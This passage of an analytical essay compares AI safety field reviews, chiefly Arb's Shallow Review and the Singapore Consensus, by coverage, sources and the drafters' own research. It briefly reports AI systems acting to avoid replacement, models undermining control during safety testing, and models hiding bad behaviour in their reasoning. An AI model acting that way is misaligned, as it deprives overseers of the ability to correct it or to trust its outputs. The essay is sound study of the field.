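A difference of a few months can affect what a review covers. According to its *Methodology*, Arb Research's Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety covers the twelve months to 30 November 2025, so it could include nearly seven months of research that came too late for the Singapore Consensus. During that time, research grew on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow bad task makes it misbehave much more widely. The Singapore Consensus cites the original paper in a single sentence about models' values. By December, the Shallow Review had a separate entry on the subject,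 with 17 works.

Older agendas allow a fairer comparison. The next table compares the links in the shallow review with the number of works the first Singapore Consensus cites on each agenda and the share of its text on each. The Consensus's reference list has 148 entries, or 142 without duplicates. The text shares are based on the roughly 9,000 words in its main parts, except the share for evaluations, which is based on pages.

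| Agenda | Shallow review, links | Singapore, works cited | Singapore, text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations and risk assessment | 22% | 25% | 25% |
| Interpretability | 24% | 12% | 5% |
| Agent foundations and corrigibility | 4% | 4% | 2% |
| Scalable oversight | 3% | 4% | 1% |
| AI control | 3% | 2% | Under 1% |
| Guaranteed safety | Under 1% | 1% | 4% |

The two documents divide their citations among agendas in surprisingly similar proportions. Only interpretability differs greatly, by about two to one. The gaps are wider in the share of text each agenda gets. Interpretability's share in the Singapore report is a fifth of its share in the shallow review, while guaranteed safety's is several times larger. The Singapore writers seem to have drawn on the literature in much the same proportions as the volunteers, but then given some agendas far more space than others.

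The lower rows depend on very few works. The Singapore document cites two on guaranteed safety and three on AI control, so one more citation would add 0.7 percentage points. Arb also listed mainly work from a single year, whereas Song and colleagues cite work as old as Ashby's 1956 book on cybernetics. The close match on corrigibility could be partly luck.

Bengio's team left societal resilience out of the key update, as Arb did in its review a month later, but the Singapore document had covered the subject in May of the same year. A government mandate therefore did not guarantee that a document would cover resilience, which is another reason not to treat the institutional documents as one group.

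No such comparison is possible for Larks's reviews, because no institutional series existed during the six years he wrote them, and no volunteer review has yet covered 2026. The latest Singapore document came out nearly ten years after his first review and more than four years after his last, so differences between it and his reviews may be due as much to the passage of time as to who wrote them.

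### Gaps that follow from the mandate

Some of the differences would have appeared whoever wrote the documents. Arb's rules exclude misuse, policy, resilience, standards and secure data centres. The Singapore rules exclude policy research but allow any technical work that makes general-purpose AI more trustworthy. Anyone following these rules, whatever their opinions, would have included sections on tracing AI-generated content and monitoring hardware in the Singapore document but not in Arb's.

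The rules do not explain the gaps in interpretability, AI control or guaranteed safety, because all three fall within both scopes. Differences in purpose may explain some of them. Arb recorded what researchers had published, and about 200 of the works it lists are on interpretability. Of these, 44 are on sparse coding, a technique that splits a model's internal activity into simpler features. Someone writing research priorities does not need to describe 44 papers on one technique, and may reasonably use the space for a topic that has received less work.

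This explanation also fits guaranteed safety. Arb's review includes only five works on it, so the Singapore writers may have thought it neglected. The explanation fits AI control less well. That agenda was also fairly small, with 22 works, and had practical uses, yet Song and colleagues gave it about 25 words.

Comparing two documents that share some authors is a better test of the effect of purpose. Yoshua Bengio chaired the January 2025 edition of the international report, which lists Sören Mindermann as second author and Stephen Casper as sixth. Four months later, Bengio was on the planning committee for the Singapore Consensus, and Mindermann and Casper were among its writing coordinators. The Singapore document has a section on guaranteed safety and a labelled paragraph on corrigibility, while the international report has no numbered section on either. These people had not changed their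 minds about the field in four months, but their task had changed from providing evidence about risks to identifying research worth funding.

Both documents also had other authors, so the match is imperfect. Still, the example shows that shared authors do not guarantee similar coverage, and that a new purpose can lead to coverage of an agenda that the same people had given no section before.

However, who wrote each document may have affected its purpose and scope. Arb was free to set its own scope. Gavin widened the scope of the 2023 review on other people's advice, and a different team might have widened it further. The Singapore writers had less choice because their hosts had asked for technical research that governments could support.

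### Which sources the writers used

Writers who read different sources will find different research, even if they share opinions. Volunteers in AI safety publish much of their work on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where officials and many academics would not think to look. The first Singapore Consensus lists no references from either site. The table sorts its entries by where the writers say they found each work.

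| Source of the entry | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 86 | 58% |
| Journals, conferences, books and a thesis | 28 | 19% |
| AI companies | 13 | 9% |
| Non-profits and research groups | 13 | 9% |
| Governments and public bodies | 4 | 3% |
| Other | 4 | 3% |
| LessWrong and the Alignment Forum | 0 | 0% |

Informality cannot be the reason Song and colleagues cite no forum posts, because they cite posts from Anthropic's alignment blog and, twice, a blog post by the evaluation group Apollo Research called "We need a science of evals". They also cite many preprints, which researchers can put on arXiv without peer review. They do not state a rule on sources. Perhaps they wanted a recognised organisation or archive behind each work, or nobody on the team thought to search the forums.

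Forum writing did reach them indirectly. One of the arXiv papers they cite is Evan Hubinger's overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI, which he first posted on the Alignment Forum in 2020. Once he put it on arXiv, people who never visited the forum could cite it like any other paper.

Arb searched much more widely, covering both forums, several people's lists of links, conference pages and a year of Twitter. This does not mean that its review, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, is mostly forum posts. Of the roughly 100 works listed between the entries on OpenAI and on unlearning, only four have an author with an obvious forum username, such as joshc.

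The count of four forum posts is certainly too low, because many people post under their own names. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, for example, appears in the DeepMind entry under its first author, Neel Nanda. The full author list in *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety*'s entry on pragmatic interpretability includes usernames such as CallumMcDougall. But most of the 100 titles look like ordinary research papers. The team had been looking beyond the forums since the previous edition, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*.

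The two 2025 documents also cite at least six of the same works, including Google DeepMind's plan for making artificial general intelligence safe, Anthropic's recommended research directions, OpenAI's study of how models hide bad behaviour in their written reasoning, and a paper on testing models by tampering with them. The DeepMind plan and Anthropic's recommendations are also among the 13 frameworks the Singapore committee based its draft on, so the volunteers and the committee were reading some of the same guides to the field.

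The choice of sources probably mattered most for theory. Song and colleagues cite about six works on corrigibility and agent foundations. Three date from 2018 or earlier, including the 2015 paper in which Nate Soares and others set out the problem of corrigibility. A reader could learn from these works why an agent might resist being switched off, but little about what theorists had tried since. Arb lists ten recent works on agent foundations alone, though some might have come out too late for the Singapore writers to cite.

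Citation between the two groups also went mainly one way. Arb's review lists the Singapore Consensus and the International AI Safety Report among other reviews, while the Singapore Consensus cites no volunteer review. An official who starts from the Singapore Consensus would therefore find no reference to the volunteers' work.

### Writing about a disagreement

Unlike Arb, the Singapore writers also needed text that competing companies and governments could accept. If this need shaped the content, its effects should be clearest on a subject that experts disagree about. Few subjects divide them more than loss of control, in which AI systems escape human control and people have no clear way to regain it.

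Song and colleagues quote the International AI Safety Report on the split among experts over the likelihood of loss of control. A middle group gives it a modest chance but takes it seriously because the harm could be so great. Song and colleagues then mention a public statement in which leading AI researchers and company heads compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. They conclude that better methods of assessing the risk are needed because opinions differ.

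Because the participants quoted a report that governments had already backed, they did not have to agree on a probability, or even on new wording. Sceptics and worried researchers can also both support the conclusion, which calls for better measurement.

Arb was blunter and printed a table of the probabilities of disaster stated by leaders of five AI companies, from about zero to 25 per cent, next to each company's average score in outside safety ratings. Officials from several countries would have found such a table hard to approve, particularly with employees of some of those companies present.

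Evaluations take up a quarter of the Singapore document, more likely because so much research on them was going on in 2025 than because the document required agreement. People who disagree about a danger can still agree to test for it, but evaluations make up nearly the same share of Arb's links, and Arb didn't need anyone's agreement.

The writers also stated a risk more firmly once they had more evidence, despite needing to agree. In 2025 Song and colleagues wrote that AI systems were not yet capable enough for a loss of control, though some had used limited abilities to avoid being replaced. A year later Bengio and colleagues wrote in the second Singapore Consensus that models' efforts to undermine control were "now a major challenge to safety testing in practice". They also wrote that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods, a criticism the participating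 companies probably did not welcome.

The need for agreement therefore visibly affected the wording, but there is less evidence that it determined which research agendas were included. The first edition gave guaranteed safety its own section, even though it is not an obvious choice for a committee trying to avoid argument, since many researchers doubt that anyone can prove much about a large neural network.

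### The drafters' own research

The planning committee and writing coordinators of the first Singapore Consensus were 12 people in total, with Max Tegmark in both groups. At least 17 of the 142 works in the reference list (12 per cent) have one or more of them as an author. Casper has seven, Bengio, Mindermann, Stuart Russell and Tegmark have four each, and Dawn Song has one. These counts are minimums because the reference list shortens long author lists.

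The drafters' citations of their own work do not show that they favoured it. The organisers chose well-known researchers, and a list of priorities that avoided all their papers would have had strange gaps. Russell, for instance, helped to develop assistance games, so any fair account of that research would cite him. It would be more useful to check whether the drafters' own projects got more space than one would expect from the literature on them.

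Guaranteed safety is the clearest case. The document gives it about 335 words and cites two works on it. Tegmark co-wrote both, and Bengio and Russell, who were also on the committee, co-wrote one of them. Interpretability gets about 470 words and 17 works. That is roughly 170 words per cited work for guaranteed safety and 28 for interpretability.

Another case is Bengio's "Scientist AI", a proposed system that would try to understand the world without pursuing goals in it. Song and colleagues suggest using it as a guardrail. Before an AI agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action broke any plausible reading of the safety rules, and block the action if that probability was too high. The description is about 45 words long, almost twice the length of the description of AI control in the next bullet point. Arb's review, by contrast, lists 2 works on Scientist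 AI and 22 on AI control.

However, Arb included Scientist AI even though nobody on Arb's team had co-written the proposal. This suggests that the idea deserved a place on any reasonably full list, and that Bengio's membership of the committee affected, at most, how much space it got.

Tegmark's influence is easier to see in a section on avoiding dangerous capabilities, which includes a figure from *Keep the Future Human*, an essay by Anthony Aguirre published by the Future of Life Institute. Tegmark has close ties to the institute, and the second Singapore Consensus lists it as his affiliation. The figure shows artificial general intelligence as the overlap of three properties: autonomy, generality and intelligence. A robotic lawnmower has only autonomy, and a program that predicts protein shapes has intelligence in one narrow field. According to this argument, people can easily control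 either of them, but control becomes difficult when one system has all three properties.

The writers then recommend three lines of research, each meant to remove one of the properties. They cite work only for the one on limiting a system's generality, and both citations are to the same paper. They seem to have structured the section around the figure, with little published research behind two of its three parts. A team that had started from the literature would probably have organised it differently.

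They also twice recommend research on whether a chain of AI systems, each supervising a slightly more capable one, would be reliable. Both times they cite a paper from April 2025, the month of the Singapore meeting. Tegmark is one of its four authors, and two of the others, Joshua Engels and Subhash Kantamneni, took part in the conference. The first passage credits "an MIT group" without mentioning that one of its members helped write the document.

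The second edition offers a rough test of these suspicions, because Tegmark stayed on the steering committee but was no longer a writing coordinator. The passage on guaranteed safety shrank from about 335 words to 125. Casper, who had studied how attackers tamper with open-weight models, became one of three lead writers, and the passage on those models grew from 180 words to 450. One would expect both changes if writers gave more space to what they knew best.

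Each change has another explanation. Bengio and colleagues report that open-weight models had come close to the best closed ones and were involved in many cases of misuse, which is reason enough for a longer passage. They also describe current formal proof methods as impractical for the most advanced systems. Casper was already a coordinator in the first year, so his promotion was a smaller change than Tegmark's departure. The timing is consistent with an effect of authorship but does not establish one.

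### The same test for the volunteers

The shallow reviewers seem to have had little research of their own to promote. None of the five people who wrote the previous edition is named on any of the roughly 100 works in the first part of the 2025 review, although the review often lists only the first author. One of the five, McAleese, has studied the growth of AI safety by counting organisations and staff, but that is research about the field and does not fall under any agenda in the review.

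Arb's interests more likely came from its clients. According to Longterm Wiki, these include the research group FAR AI and the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, which also paid for the review. FAR AI's head, Adam Gleave, is listed in the review as a contact and as an author. The connection is worth knowing about, but it isn't evidence of favour, because Gleave is a well-known researcher whom any such review would probably include.

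Experts who helped with the review had interests too. Nanda is a named author of 4 of the 14 works listed for Google DeepMind and of 2 of the 3 under pragmatic interpretability. Filip Sondej, whom the team also thanks, wrote or co-wrote 3 of the 18 works on unlearning. Both may just publish a lot. But a researcher who checks an entry on his own subject will notice if his paper is missing, and researchers who were never asked may not know the entry exists.

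Larks had once interned at MIRI and favoured it for years as a donor, but he stopped giving in 2018 because he could not see its work. He still criticised the group, though his loyalty may have affected the attention he gave it.

Overlap in authorship between the two sides makes their agreement less informative. Casper, who contributed to both institutional series and Arb's review, also co-wrote the paper on tampering that Arb and the Singapore writers both cite. If the volunteers and the institutions agree that people can easily strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, that agreement partly reflects one expert's view. The experiments behind the claim support it better than the number of documents that repeat it.

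### Surveys by academics without a mandate

Academic surveys fall between the two groups. The people who wrote them mostly work at universities or companies, as many of the Singapore contributors do, but no government asked for the surveys. If writers looked beyond the model itself only because of government involvement, these surveys should be as narrow in scope as Arb's review.

In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), Dan Hendrycks and three co-authors divided the subject into robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. Systemic safety concerns the world around a model, and includes using machine learning to defend computers against attack and to help institutions make better decisions. It is a clear forerunner of what the Singapore Consensus later called societal resilience. Hendrycks also covered systemic safety in a textbook chapter, which Song and colleagues cite.

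Later surveys were also broad. Jiaming Ji and others organised their 2023 survey of alignment around robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality, and also discussed governance. In 2024 Usman Anwar and others described 18 challenges for making language models safe, including a group on society and its institutions. Arb chose a narrower scope for its own review, but these surveys show that researchers without any mandate can choose a wide one.

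Ji's group made interpretability one of its four main principles. That prominence is closer to Arb's review, where interpretability takes up a large share, than to the Singapore report, where it is a subsection. This fits the explanation that the documents differ because their purposes differ, since a comprehensive survey has to describe large bodies of research whether or not they have produced useful tools.

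The surveys are not fully independent of the Singapore documents. The planning committee used all three in its draft, and Hendrycks and Jacob Steinhardt, two of the four people who wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, came to the 2025 meeting. The committee was also drawing partly on its own members' earlier views, because at least two of the other frameworks had authors among the drafters. Bengio, Song and Mindermann had worked on the *Science* article about extreme risks, and Casper on the list of open problems in technical AI governance.

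Rohin Shah wrote the volunteer review of 2018 and 2019 that Larks's readers could use as an alternative guide. The Singapore committee did not use that review, but it did use Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan, whose first author is Shah. The comparison is inexact, because the plan was more recent and much closer to what the committee needed. Still, it suggests that the committee had no objection to people from the volunteer community, provided they wrote in a form and for an organisation it recognised.

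### Two outside yardsticks

In all the documents so far, a few people decided how much space to give each agenda. Two other kinds of study rely less on a few people's judgment, one by counting publications and the other by asking many experts for scores.

Oscar Delaney and his co-authors took the first approach and mapped the safety research that leading AI companies had published. In the Singapore document, Song and colleagues use this study to argue that too few people work on model organisms, which are deliberately flawed test models. The document gives the subject its own section, while Arb's review has no heading for it. In this case, the Singapore committee had an outside reason for giving an agenda prominence. However, its reference list omits the study, so a reader who wants to check the claim has only Delaney's surname to search for.

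A count of company papers is a limited standard for the whole field. Companies may not publish work on security or misuse because it could help attackers, and a small number of papers on a topic does not show that more would be useful. The count also depends on which categories someone chooses.

The second approach is to ask experts for their judgements directly. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) questioned 53 experts from universities, industry and civil society. Their report is dated May 2025, the month the first Singapore Consensus came out. They listed 105 research areas and asked the experts to score them from 1 to 5 on importance (how likely the research was to significantly reduce harm from AI) and tractability (how far $10 million could bring significant progress).

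Field reviews usually combine judgements of importance and tractability. Suppose experts rate tests of hacking ability 4 for importance and 4 for tractability, and rate corrigibility 5 and 2. A donor with $10 million to spend this year would probably choose the tests, while a ministry planning for twenty years might prefer corrigibility. A single priority list would not show that the choice depends on how much money and time each has.

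O'Brien and colleagues wanted to find out which research would reduce risk most per additional dollar, which is close to the question Larks had asked about charities. They also chose the 105 areas to include, so their authorship affected the survey before anyone answered it. They encouraged experts to rate only the areas they knew. This avoids uninformed guesses, but people tend to think well of the subject they chose to work on, so a small agenda with devoted researchers could score higher than it would among outsiders.

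The small number of ratings is another difficulty. If each expert rated 20 areas, the survey would have about 1,060 ratings, or ten per area. One person changing a score from 2 to 5 would then move an area's average by 0.3. Testing for an effect of authorship would mean comparing academics, company employees and people from civil society, with only three or four ratings from each group for a typical area. A survey would need several times as many experts to show whether people in different institutions have different priorities.
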